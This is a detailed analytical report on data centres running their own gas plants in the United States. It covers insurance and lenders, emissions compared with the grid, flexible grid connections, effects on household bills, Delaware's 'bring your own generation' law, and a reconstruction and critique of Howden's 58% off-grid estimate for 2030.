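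The most useful evidence against the brokers' case comes from Willis, because it is a broker itself. In July 2026 it warned that data centre risks were "not being fully understood or quantified" and that many firms might be buying cover "beyond their actual exposure", according to InsuranceERM. A client worried about gaps in its insurance may have too much cover for a fire and too little for a gas shortage.

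The largest technology companies may not want much cover. Peiser told Snape that they "usually take a lot of the risk themselves". A $29 million loss is small for a company that makes tens of billions of dollars in profit a year. If a ten-day gas failure happened once in 20 years, the $20 million non-damage policy would pay out an average of $1 million a year. An insurer might charge two or three times that to cover its costs and the uncertainty, so across many sites a large company would save money by paying for its own losses.

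Some companies do this through a captive, an insurer they own that mainly covers their own risks. The captive can pay ordinary losses and buy protection from outside insurers against very large ones. Parikos reports that sophisticated data centre operators already use captives in this way.

A developer with one data centre and a large loan could miss a repayment after ten days without income, so its lenders often decide how much insurance it buys. Parikos says lenders expect policies that cover the data centre and its power plant together. They may also want an independent adviser to check the insurance before they release the money, and the right to take over the project after a serious loss. Peiser expects outside financing to require more insurance than a large technology company would buy for itself.

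Regulators have not settled who should bear these losses. Three prudential regulators, which supervise the financial soundness of banks and insurers, gave Wood three different answers, none of which addressed who pays "when a facility goes dark".

### What the claims show

No insurer or broker seems to have published claims data that separates self-supplied data centres from those on the grid. Across all data centres, Allianz Commercial finds that water damage is the most common cause of claims, followed by wilful acts such as theft and cybercrime, then fire and equipment breakdown. Power failure ranks fourth in what appears to be its list of the most expensive causes, behind causes that include natural catastrophes and wilful acts. Business interruption adds the most to the cost of claims.

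Lockton describes a similar pattern, in which most losses are small and come from faulty equipment, cooling problems and electrical failures, but even a minor incident can cost far more in lost business than in repairs. These findings support the brokers' emphasis on lost income, but they don't show that private power plants fail more often than the grid. The many water claims suggest that leaking cooling pipes are still more common than broken turbines.

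Modelling of future losses also supports the brokers. Allianz Commercial's *The data center construction boom* cites an estimate that climate risks could reduce the value of the world's existing data centres by $388 billion. Business interruption makes up almost a third of the modelled losses, and more than 90% of that comes from disruption to suppliers rather than direct damage to the data centres. If those shares apply to the $388 billion, supplier disruption accounts for more than $100 billion. But an electric utility is also a supplier, and a data centre that left the grid to run on gas would still depend on its gas company.

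Insurers lack claims data partly because these projects are new. xAI's first turbines arrived in Memphis in June 2024, and the first buildings at Abilene opened in 2025. Decades of records from ordinary gas plants give insurers a reasonable guide to how often turbines break and what they cost to repair. But those turbines mostly served whole cities, where demand is steadier than at an AI data center, whose demand can rise and fall by half every few seconds.

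## The case for faster grid connections instead

A data centre on the public grid avoids many of the risks that insurers see in self-supply, and its electricity usually costs less. Many energy analysts therefore regard private gas plants as an expensive second best and want governments to shorten the wait for a grid connection. Cohen, Sylla and Choudhary (2026) make this argument in *The Case for Grid-Connected Data Centers*, written for RMI, a US think tank that promotes clean energy. In Heatmap's *What Data Centers Hooking Up to the Grid Means for Clean Energy* (2026), Cohen says that onsite gas may cost 50% to 100% more than grid electricity, and that developers pay the difference because they care far more about speed than price.

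BloombergNEF makes a more detailed case in its report of 11 November 2026, commissioned by Michael Bloomberg's charity, Bloomberg Philanthropies. Bloomberg also founded BloombergNEF's parent company, and the charity has long funded campaigns against coal and gas plants, so a preference for the grid is unsurprising. But BloombergNEF concedes that most policies for speeding up connections are too new to evaluate.

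### How much gas developers have planned

BloombergNEF counted 181 GW of proposed gas-fired capacity beside data centres worldwide, 165 GW (91%) of it in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). The worldwide count was 114 GW in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026), so it grew by almost 60% in eight months.

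Developers will not build all 165 GW. Cleanview counted only 4.9 GW of onsite gas plants operating at US data centres by the autumn and another 15.8 GW under construction, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting. Human Progress quotes an estimate from Cleanview's founder, Michael Thomas, that about 30% of proposed US gas projects have historically reached commercial operation. At that rate, developers would complete about 50 GW.

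### Emissions compared with the grid

BloombergNEF estimates that if developers built and ran every announced US plant, the plants would emit the equivalent of 345 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. That is 23% of the US power sector's 2025 emissions of about 1,485 million tonnes. BloombergNEF puts the increase at 10%, apparently because the data centres would otherwise use grid electricity, which also comes partly from fossil fuels. Newsroom America puts the difference between the plants' emissions and those from the grid electricity at 152 million tonnes, which is 10% of the 2025 total.

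*Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak, 2026) gives 20% rather than 10%, despite covering fewer plants, because it counts everything the plants would emit. The 10% figure better measures the harm done by leaving the grid. It would fall to about 3% if developers completed only 30% of the capacity.

BloombergNEF's two totals imply that onsite gas emits about 79% more than grid power for the same electricity. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather independently calculated a similar gap in *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions* (2026). He estimates that piston engines emit about 740 kg per megawatt-hour and simple gas turbines about 705 kg, which is 63% to 80% more than average grid power. These figures include methane that leaks from gas wells, pipelines and the engines. Without the leaks, the gap is 31% to 63%.

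The average across existing plants can mislead, though, because utilities have to supply a new data centre by running some plants harder or building new ones, and the new ones often burn gas. For one Meta data centre in Louisiana, the local utility increased the number of gas plants it planned from three to ten, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). It also reports that PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator, accepted proposals in August for more than 200 GW of new plants, nearly half of it gas. Kevin Kircher of Purdue University calculated that building them all would raise the fossil share of PJM's power from 61% to 67%.

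Grid connections would still cut emissions in that case, but by less. A utility can build a more efficient combined-cycle plant. In Cheyenne, Wyoming, where coal makes the local grid about as polluting as onsite gas, Hausfather finds that engines and simple turbines emit 55% to 64% more than a new combined-cycle plant would, which means the combined-cycle plant would avoid 35% to 39% of their emissions. But utilities face the same wait for turbines as data centre developers.

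### How a temporary plant can become permanent

BloombergNEF worries more about how long the plants will run than about their first few years. Many developers intend to use their turbines only until they get a grid connection, but once they have paid for the machines, continuing to run them can be the cheapest choice.

Suppose a company owns the turbines at its 100 MW data centre. Before construction, it compares the full cost of onsite power, perhaps $165 per megawatt-hour, with a utility price of $80, and plans to switch to the grid as soon as it can. When the connection arrives three years later, the company has already paid for the turbines, and running them costs only the gas and maintenance, say $50 per megawatt-hour. Staying on gas would save $26 million a year, so the company might not switch until the turbines needed replacing.

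A data center owner that rents its turbines has less reason to keep using them once it has grid power, because it can return them and stop paying rent. xAI removed most of its turbines at Colossus 1 after it got grid power, but it is installing permanent ones at Southaven.

As a grid adds wind and solar power, its operator can also turn down the gas plants connected to it whenever that power is plentiful. An off-grid plant has to keep burning gas unless its owner builds solar panels and storage beside it. BloombergNEF finds that renewables have so far played an extremely limited role at such sites because they need more land and cannot produce power on demand.

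### Clearing speculative requests

A utility that receives ten requests for 100 MW each may have to plan for 1,000 MW of new demand, even if six of the applicants are only trying out sites. The other four then wait while engineers study lines and substations that nobody will need. When the six withdraw, the engineers may have to repeat the studies, because each withdrawal changes how much power will flow over the remaining lines.

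Utilities have two main ways to filter the requests. They can require evidence that a project is real, such as control of the land. BloombergNEF finds that these "maturity requirements" are simple and cost credible developers little, but there is minimal evidence that strict ones lead to faster connections. Utilities can also make applicants risk money through fees, deposits or minimum bills, and the evidence for this is better. AEP Ohio cut its list of requests from more than 30 GW to 13 GW with a tariff for large customers that makes a new data centre pay for at least 85% of the power it books, even if it uses less.

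A minimum bill deters speculators from booking 500 MW "just in case", because they would owe money even if they never used it. It also gives a developer with its own turbines a reason to switch to the grid when the connection is ready, because the developer will owe the utility money either way.

The Ohio figures show that applicants left the queue, but not that those that stayed got power sooner. Some that left may have been serious companies that could not afford the commitment or decided to build their own plants. The remaining 13 GW is also far more than any utility can connect quickly. Canary Media's *Data center demand is soaring, and off-grid gas won't fix the problem* reports that the most new data centre demand the grid has absorbed in one year is 7 GW.

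Texas is trying to speed up connection studies by assessing many requests together, in a process called Batch Zero. BloombergNEF has seen no evidence yet that it helps. Some countries rank applicants instead of taking them in the order they applied. Spain uses sustainability criteria, while German grid operators give more weight to whether a project is technically ready.

### Flexible connections

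Grids have to meet demand in the busiest hours of the year, so they have spare capacity the rest of the time. Under a flexible, or non-firm, connection, a utility connects a data centre before all the grid upgrades are complete, and the data centre agrees to use less power when the grid is short of capacity.

For example, the lines into a district might have a capacity of 1,000 MW. Existing customers use up to 950 MW, but they exceed 900 MW for only about 50 hours a year, mostly on hot afternoons. A new 100 MW data centre with an ordinary connection would push the peak to 1,050 MW, so the utility would have to build another line first. If the data centre agreed to draw only 50 MW during those 50 hours, it could connect without the new line. It would give up 2,500 MWh of grid power a year, or 0.3% of what it uses.

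The data centre could cut its draw from the grid by postponing work, sending it to a data centre in another region, or running on batteries or onsite generators. *Data centres for grids*, an October 2026 analysis by the clean energy think tank Ember, estimates that only 3% of data centre capacity is available for load shifting, which means moving work to another time or place. Much of the work can't wait, because a customer who asks a chatbot a question wants an answer right away.

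At Ember's figure of 3%, the 100 MW data centre could shift only 3 MW of the 50 MW it promised to give up, and would need another source for the remaining 47 MW. A grid operator that wanted 100 MW of relief from load shifting alone would need more than 3.3 GW of data centres. Ember finds that onsite generation offers the grid more relief and that the two methods work best together. However, it relied on assumptions from other studies because data centres publish little data.

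Ember estimates that data centres can move only a limited amount of their work, but they can also stop some of it. Pandey and colleagues estimate that data centres earn $10 million to $12 million of revenue per megawatt. At that rate, switching off half of the 100 MW data centre for 50 hours a year would lose about $3 million. Cohen told Heatmap that onsite gas costs roughly $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour, which may be 50% to 100% more than grid power. Running entirely on its own gas plant would therefore cost the data centre about $29 million to $72 million a year more than using the grid. On those figures, a flexible connection would cost much less, even for a data centre with no backup.

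Contracts may be a bigger obstacle than lost revenue. A company that promises customers 99.9% availability can interrupt its service for less than nine hours a year, so it would need batteries or generators for the rest of the 50 hours. Four-hour batteries could cover a typical afternoon peak, and turbines could cover a longer one. A company might still buy turbines, but it would run them for 50 hours a year instead of 8,760.

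Flexible connections help less at a site with no suitable power line nearby, because the utility still has to build a substation and wait for transformers. Flexible connections also don't help much where the grid is short of power for weeks at a time, because the data centre would then need something close to a full power station of its own.

### The effect on other customers' bills

Connecting data centres faster could also raise everyone else's bills sooner. Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University published the most prominent evidence for this in *Nature Energy* on 9 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026), they studied electricity demand and new infrastructure on four large US grids over six years, using data on roughly 4,000 built and planned data centres.

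Feng and You tied $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs to data centres' growth in 2025. Data centres paid $3.12 billion of this. Residents bore most of the remaining $5.13 billion, with the heaviest burden on lower-income and rural households.

In 2025, data centres also raised wholesale electricity prices by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and almost 17% around Dallas and Fort Worth. Arshad notes that wholesale prices make up about 30% to 50% of a household bill, so a 20% rise would add 6% to 10% if the utility passed it on in full. Bot Mutiny reports that two other studies found smaller effects on bills.

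Technology companies dispute that they are a burden. Amazon cites a study by the consultancy E3, which found that Amazon's data centres in some regions pay more than it costs to supply them. For a typical 100 MW site, the surplus was $3.4 million in 2025. This finding is compatible with the Cornell result, which covers four whole grids rather than one company in selected regions.

Local rules may explain much of the variation. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from a think tank that receives funding from technology companies, notes that some regions pay generators a reservation fee based on forecast demand. Household bills there can rise before anyone has built a data centre. Speculative requests can raise bills further if they inflate the forecast, so clearing them from the queue might save households money as well as shorten the wait for a connection.

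The Cornell study supports higher charges for data centres more than it supports keeping them off the grid. The $5.13 billion is less than 1% of the roughly $700 billion a year that Citigroup's projection implies for Big Tech's AI spending, so the industry could afford to pay it. Private gas plants don't fully protect other customers either. Newsroom America reports a warning from Matthias Fripp of the research group Energy Innovation that the plants' demand for gas could raise prices for the roughly 60% of US households that heat or cook with it.

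Voters have been less interested in these distinctions. On 3 November they rejected data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and a summer survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 61% of adults opposed new data centres in their area. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that off-grid sites also face a local backlash.

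### What Delaware and other states require

Some states have responded by making data centres pay for what they need. Maryland's new law requires them to pay higher rates, sign long contracts or fund infrastructure directly, according to The Daily Record (2026). New Jersey's legislature sent its governor a bill with a similar aim, covering data centres of 50 MW or more (Lutz, 2026, *New Jersey lawmakers send data center tariff bill to governor*).

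Delaware went further on 26 August 2026, when Governor Matt Meyer signed House Bill 445, which its sponsor called the first "bring your own generation" law enacted by any state (Delaware Office of the Governor, 2026, *Governor Matt Meyer Signs Energy Consumer Protection Legislation*). The reasoning is that if a data centre adds as much power as it uses, other customers should not have to compete for what remains. *Delaware General Assembly roundup* (Marble, 2026) reports that an independent analysis had found that proposed data centres could raise the state's wholesale prices by as much as 80%.

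Despite its name, the law does not require each data centre to build a power station on its own land. Legislators softened it considerably before passing it. The table compares the final terms with the official summary of the original bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill 445* (2026).

| Requirement | Bill as introduced in May | Law as signed in August |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for covering all its electricity | Tenth year of operation | Within ten years of starting operation |
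| Where the power may come from | Delaware only | Delaware or nearby states |
| How the data centre gets it | Produces it | Produces or buys it |
| Type of power | Renewable | A share must be renewable, following the state's standard for utilities, and nuclear counts towards that share |

Delaware's standard rises to 40% renewable power by 2035, so gas could supply much of the rest. The law applies to facilities that draw about 75 MW or more, though the threshold is 30 MW for some, according to BillTrack50's *DE HB445* (2026). A June version would have barred these facilities from connecting until a quarter of their generation was running, according to the Delaware Division of the Public Advocate's *HB 445 Talking Points for Legislature* (2026). It is unclear whether that rule survived the final amendments.

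A developer could therefore comply without supplying any of its own power, by signing a contract for a new wind farm and a new gas plant in Pennsylvania and drawing all its electricity from the public grid. It would still need a grid connection and might wait years for one. News reports that states now "require" companies to supply their own power can make the Delaware law sound like a mandate for onsite turbines.

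The law also measures electricity over a whole year. Delaware House Democrats describe the requirement as enough new energy to meet 100% of a facility's "annual electricity needs". A 100 MW data centre uses 876,000 MWh a year, which a 400 MW solar farm could produce if it averaged a quarter of its full output. The solar farm would produce nothing on a winter evening, when the data centre would still draw 100 MW. The data centre would meet the annual requirement, but the grid would need as much capacity at that hour as it would without the solar farm.

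A second law, House Bill 233, deals with part of this problem. It makes large facilities the first customers to lose power in a grid emergency unless they generate their own. This works like a crude flexible connection and, unlike the first law, gives developers a reason to install onsite generators. It also creates a separate class of electricity rates, so that utilities charge data centres for the upgrades they cause instead of spreading the cost across households.

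BloombergNEF finds that requiring data centres to add generation to the grid can get them connected sooner, but that the climate effect depends on the rules. In much of the United States, a developer can meet such a requirement with a new gas plant alone. Ireland's rules will probably also lead to new gas plants, but they make developers match 80% of their annual demand with additional renewable energy.

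## How much power must come from outside the grid by 2030

Good grid connection policies could make most onsite gas plants unnecessary if data centres will need a tenth of their electricity from private plants by 2030, but faster connections can solve only part of the problem if the share is more than half. Howden's estimate of this share is much higher than most others and depends heavily on one assumption.

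According to Arshad, the estimate combines Howden's growth rates (19% a year for power to data centres and 2% for grid capacity) with data centres' 5% share of grid capacity in 2025. If that share stayed at 5% through 2030, data centres would have to get up to 58% of their power, roughly 110 GW, from outside the grid. The 58% is not a forecast, and Howden considers it unlikely.

### Rebuilding the estimate

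The published growth rates are enough to reproduce the calculation approximately. Data centres' demand multiplies by 1.19 each year. If their share of the grid stays at 5%, the power they take from it grows only as fast as the grid does, by a factor of 1.02. After n years, the share of their power that has to come from elsewhere is:

off-grid share = 1 − (1.02/1.19)^n

Since 1.02/1.19 is exactly 6/7, the share of demand that the grid covers shrinks by a seventh each year. The off-grid share is 54% after five years and 60% after six.

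Howden's 58% lies between the two. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because even growth rates of 19.49% and 1.5%, which round to the published ones, give only 56% after five years. Howden may have counted from the middle of 2025 to the end of 2030, or used a growth rate closer to 21% for the coming years.

The estimate also implies totals that Arshad does not give. If 110 GW is 58% of data centres' power in 2030, they need about 190 GW, of which the grid supplies 80 GW. If that 80 GW is 5% of the grid's capacity, the whole grid has 1,600 GW. At 2% growth a year, the grid had about 1,450 GW in 2025, and data centres took about 72 GW of it.

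### The fixed 5% share

On a 1,600 GW grid, 190 GW is about 12% of capacity. If data centres could take 12% of the grid instead of 5%, the same demand would require no self-supply at all. (This is a share of capacity, and is only by coincidence close to the forecasts that data centres will use about 12% of the country's electricity.)

Howden's growth rates imply that data centres' share of grid capacity rose from about 0.1% in 2000 to 2.3% in 2020. The share then more than doubled by 2025, while nearly all the large sites still ran on grid power. If it grew by the same factor from 2025 to 2030, it would reach almost 11%.

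A fixed share also means the grid would supply data centres with only 8 GW more in 2030 than in 2025, or about 1.5 GW a year. Canary Media reported that the grid has already absorbed 7 GW of new data centre demand in a single year.

Under this condition, doubling the grid's growth from 2% to 4% a year would reduce the off-grid share after five years only from 54% to 49%, because data centres would still get just 5% of the new capacity. The 58% is therefore not evidence that grid expansion is futile, since the calculation assumes that data centres will get almost none of what is added.

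There is still good reason to doubt that they could take 12%, because other customers need more electricity too. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), the latest estimates from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, compares its own forecast with one from the organisation that monitors the reliability of North America's grids. Together the forecasts imply that everyone else's consumption will grow by 24% between 2024 and 2030, and that data centres will account for only 33% of the total growth. McKinsey's *Powering AI* puts their share at about 75% over the next decade.

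The table applies those percentages to Howden's implied figures, assuming data centres keep their 72 GW from 2025 and get a given share of the 150 GW the grid adds by 2030. This is a rough test, because the 33% and 75% are shares of growth in demand, not of new power plants.

| Data centres' share of new grid capacity | Grid power for data centres in 2030 | Power needed from elsewhere | Off-grid share |
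|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, Howden's condition | 80 GW | 110 GW | 58% |
| 33%, from Smith and colleagues | 122 GW | 68 GW | 36% |
| 75%, from McKinsey | 185 GW | 5 GW | 3% |

For the same demand and the same grid, the answer can therefore be almost anywhere between 3% and 58%, depending on how much of the new capacity other customers need. Howden's growth rates cannot show how much that is.

The kind of capacity also matters, because a gigawatt of solar panels adds as much to a national total as a gigawatt of gas turbines. Supplying data centres from a grid that adds mostly solar would be harder than it appears from the table, unless the grid also added a lot of storage.

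### Testing the 19%

Growth of 19% a year for 25 years would have multiplied the power supplied to data centres by about 77, far more than the increase in Berkeley Lab's estimates of consumption.

The *2024 U.S. Data Center Energy Use Report* (Shehabi, 2025) summarises the laboratory's work since the 2000s, including a 2007 report which found that US data centres' electricity use had doubled between 2001 and 2006, growing 15% a year. Data Center Dynamics reports that consumption later stayed at about 60 TWh from 2014 to 2016, after years in which more efficient equipment and the move to cloud computing had offset the demand for more computing. At 19% a year, it would have risen by 42% in those two years.

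Growth resumed as AI servers spread. The Department of Energy's *DOE Releases New Report Evaluating Increase in Electricity Demand from Data Centers* puts data center consumption at 58 TWh in 2014 and 176 TWh in 2023, and Smith and colleagues estimate 192 TWh for 2024. Consumption multiplied by about 3.3 from 2014 to 2024, or grew 13% a year. Growth of 19% a year would have multiplied it by 5.7 over the same period.

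Growth between 2006 and 2014 can't make up the difference. For consumption to have grown by an average of 19% a year from 2001 to 2024, it would have had to increase more than eightfold in those eight years, from only about 7 TWh in 2006. Shehabi's summary of the 2007 report mentions only a possible further doubling by 2011.

Howden's historical growth rate of 19% a year looks much too high for total consumption since 2000, but it is more plausible as a guide to the next few years. Smith and colleagues at Berkeley Lab forecast 521 to 843 TWh in 2030, which requires growth of 18% to 28% a year from 2024. Their central forecast of 649 TWh requires 22.5% a year. Howden's rate is near the bottom of their range.

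Forecasts of demand growth differ enough to change the answer considerably. The next table varies only demand growth and keeps Howden's 5% share and 2% grid growth. The 10% rate is an illustration, and the others come from Howden or from forecasts. The S&P Global rate is calculated from its *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report*, which forecasts that consumption will rise from 366 TWh in 2025 to 728 TWh in 2030.

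| Yearly growth in demand | Origin of the rate | Off-grid share after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Illustration | 31% |
| 15% | S&P Global | 45% |
| 19% | Howden | 54% |
| 22.5% | Smith and colleagues | 60% |
| 27% | McKinsey | 67% |

Two prominent forecasts assume faster demand growth than Howden's report does, and they would require even more self-supply if data centres could take no more than 5% of the grid. Howden's estimate is therefore not so high because of its assumed demand growth.

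### What Howden may have counted

"Power to data centres" could mean the electricity they consume, the most they can draw at once, or the capacity of the sites in a particular database. Smith (2025), in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, warns that converting between these measures can be difficult, because Berkeley Lab mainly reports electricity consumed while the industry tends to report the rated capacity of its buildings.

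A data centre's size in megawatts can be correctly stated in several ways. Smith and colleagues define its power capacity as the power it can supply to its computing equipment. Its grid interconnection capacity is the power its operator requests from the utility, which also covers cooling, other systems and a safety margin. The operator of a data centre with 100 MW of computers might request 150 MW and use 80 MW on average.

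Howden's 5% implies 72 GW in 2025, which is almost certainly not average consumption. Berkeley Lab's 192 TWh for 2024 equals a constant draw of 22 GW, and S&P Global's 366 TWh for 2025 equals 42 GW. The 72 GW is closer to S&P Global's capacity figures. S&P Global put US data centre capacity at 62 GW in March 2026, and its research arm, 451 Research, had forecast in October 2025 that US demand would reach 75.8 GW in 2026.

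Rosanes reported that Howden used 451 Research's data in its September work. The growth rates may come from the same source, which would help to explain them, though Howden's earlier use of the data does not prove it. The October forecast leaves out data centres that companies other than the largest technology firms own and use themselves. Such sites did much of the country's computing in 2000.

Demand recorded in a database of mainly large commercial sites can grow much faster than demand across the whole industry. Suppose a country's data centres drew 1,000 MW in 2000, of which 50 MW was in commercial sites that a research firm tracked. By 2025 total demand has risen to 7,000 MW, and 3,850 MW of it is in tracked sites, because companies have closed their own server rooms and moved the work to the cloud. Tracked demand has grown 77-fold, which matches Howden's rate, while total demand has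 grown sevenfold.

This is a guess about Howden's method, but it fits both the high growth rate and the large 2025 total. If it is right, part of the 19% reflects work moving from one kind of building to another. The grid was already powering that work, so the move would have added less new demand than the growth rate suggests.

### How much power other forecasters expect data centres to need

Even for recent years, estimates of consumption differ widely. S&P Global's figure for 2025 is 91% above Berkeley Lab's for 2024, and one year's growth explains only part of the difference. Another reason may be that S&P Global typically includes cryptocurrency mining in data centre demand, while Berkeley Lab leaves it out.

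The laboratory works from shipments of computing equipment and estimates how much electricity each device uses. In *AI data center energy in 2026*, Mytton considers the lab's 2024 report the best technical baseline for US demand, though it is sensitive to assumptions about how many AI chips companies install and how heavily they use them. In the 2026 update, raising the assumed idle power and workload of chips that answer users' requests adds 133 TWh to the 2030 forecast, more than any other single change Smith and colleagues tested.

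EPRI, a research institute that works with electric utilities, projects in *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) that data centres will use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030. The projection is based on data centres that exist, are under construction or have been announced. The consultancy Bain is more cautious, with a baseline forecast of 409 TWh.

The table compares the main forecasts for 2030 with Howden's implied total. The last column converts annual consumption into a constant power draw, which is always lower than the capacity needed to supply it.

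| Forecaster | What the figure measures | Forecast for 2030 | Equivalent constant draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howden, implied | Probably capacity | 190 GW | Unknown |
| S&P Global | Capacity | 152 GW | Unknown |
| S&P Global | Demand, including cooling but not most company-owned sites | 134 GW | Unknown |
| McKinsey | Demand from computing equipment only | 121 GW | Unknown |
| S&P Global | Consumption | 728 TWh | 83 GW |
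| Smith and colleagues | Consumption, without cryptocurrency mining | 649 TWh | 74 GW |
| Bain | Consumption | 409 TWh | 47 GW |

McKinsey's forecast of 121 GW is closer to Howden's total than it looks, because it counts only computing load. McKinsey expects 84 GW of new computing load to require about 120 GW of power once cooling and other needs are included. If the same ratio applies to existing sites, the full 121 GW would require about 173 GW.

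Other forecasts are far lower. Bain expects data centres worldwide to need 163 GW of capacity by 2030, less than Howden's figures imply for the United States alone. ITPro's *US data center power demand forecast to hit 106GW by 2035* reports that BloombergNEF expects US demand to reach 106 GW by 2035, compared with Howden's 190 GW by 2030.

### How much of it they expect to be self-supplied

S&P Global expects behind-the-meter generation to meet about a quarter of new data centre demand by 2030. Howden's 58% is a share of total demand, and the equivalent share of new demand would be more than 90%, because its figures imply that demand grows by about 118 GW between 2025 and 2030, against 110 GW of self-supply.

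A quarter of the demand added between 2026 and 2030 would be about 15 GW on S&P Global's demand forecast, which rises from 75.8 GW to 134.4 GW. It would be about 22 GW on S&P Global's capacity forecast, which starts lower and ends higher. Self-supply added in those years would therefore be 11% to 15% of the total in 2030.

S&P Global also counts 180 GW of proposed power plants at data centres and expects about 50 GW of that capacity within five years. Its figures for the demand met are lower, which is consistent because private plants need spare machines. If every site had seven turbines but needed only four to meet its demand, 50 GW of turbines would supply about 29 GW.

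According to *Power Is the New Gold Rush for AI Data Centers* (Robb, 2025), the research firm Omdia expects data centres to generate more than 35 GW of their own power by 2030. It is unclear whether that figure covers the United States or the world. It equals about 26% of S&P Global's demand forecast if it covers only the United States, and the American share is smaller if it is worldwide.

E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* reports Cleanview's finding that a third of planned data centres are behind the meter. But many planned data centres will open late or not at all.

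McKinsey, which starts from the grid's supply, estimates that US power plants have about 40 GW of spare capacity that operators can call on when needed, and that companies have committed to build another 100 GW. But 50 to 75 GW of old coal and gas plants should retire by 2030, and demand should grow by about 120 GW, leaving a shortfall of 30 to 55 GW.

This is probably a better guide than Howden's calculation to how much power the grid will lack, because McKinsey compares demand with actual and planned plants instead of fixing data centres' share in advance. Robb cites a similar estimate from Boston Consulting Group, which thinks the shortage could exceed 45 GW. Private plants may not have to fill the whole gap, because utilities could fill some of it by keeping old coal plants open, which McKinsey says they are already doing. If private plants did fill all of it, they would supply roughly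 17% to 32% of the 173 GW that McKinsey's forecast seems to imply.

McKinsey's estimate may still be too low if other customers' demand grows as quickly as in the forecast Smith and colleagues used. The 120 GW of growth equals McKinsey's figure for new data centre demand, so it seems to leave little or nothing for factories, electric cars and heating.

McKinsey also reports that in a 2025 survey of power industry leaders, nearly 60% of respondents expected to have permanent onsite generation by 2030, even after a grid connection became available. That figure is a share of respondents rather than of electricity, so it doesn't support Howden on how much power must come from outside the grid. A company with one 5 MW engine on a 100 MW campus could answer yes.

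Howden's 110 GW would also be very hard to build in time. With 30% to 75% spare capacity, developers would need 143 to 193 GW of generators, about as much as the 181 GW of proposed gas plants that BloombergNEF found worldwide. Cleanview counts only 20.7 GW of plants operating or under construction at US data centres. JLL expects only about 100 GW of new data centre capacity worldwide between 2026 and 2030, from all sources of power.

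### Connection requests and real demand

Requests to join the grid suggest a far larger shortage than any of these forecasts. McKinsey finds that they amount to nine times its projection of new data centre demand by 2030, without counting off-grid projects. If McKinsey is comparing them with the 120 GW total, the requests come to about 1,080 GW, or two-thirds of the total grid capacity implied by Howden's figures.

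Most of that demand will never exist. Some developers apply to several utilities at once, and other applicants only want to secure a connection and sell the site to a company that would build on it. Even the contracted and most likely projects total about twice McKinsey's projection.

Applicants may have kept leaving AEP Ohio's list after the new tariff cut it to 13 GW, since McKinsey puts the remaining requests at 5.64 GW.

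Howden's estimate extrapolates from past growth and does not appear to rely on connection requests, so their inflation is not an obvious flaw in it. But the requests could be distorting utilities' plans. Ben Levitt of S&P Global told the June webinar that utilities are planning for 700 TWh of new data centre demand within five years. Berkeley Lab's central forecast is for consumption to rise by only 457 TWh between 2024 and 2030. Levitt also said that expectations had risen by about 30% a quarter since early 2024, a rate that would nearly triple them every year.

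Speculative requests can also increase self-supply without using any electricity, because they make real projects wait longer. Rabobank estimates that a grid connection takes 36 to 84 months and a data centre takes 12 to 24 months to build, so a developer could have a finished building and wait one to six years for a connection. The upper end matches the maximum delay of 72 months that Howden reports, though this may be a coincidence.

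Self-supply can also be estimated from how long data centres wait for a grid connection after opening. S&P Global forecasts that demand will grow from 108 GW in 2028 to 134.4 GW in 2030. If the wait were two years, all of that growth would still depend on onsite plants at the end of 2030, which is about 26 GW, or 20% of the total. If utilities cut the wait to one year, the figure would be about 14 GW, or 10%. If the wait grew to four years, nearly all the growth since 2026 would still be off the grid, and self-supply would reach about 59 GW, or 44%.
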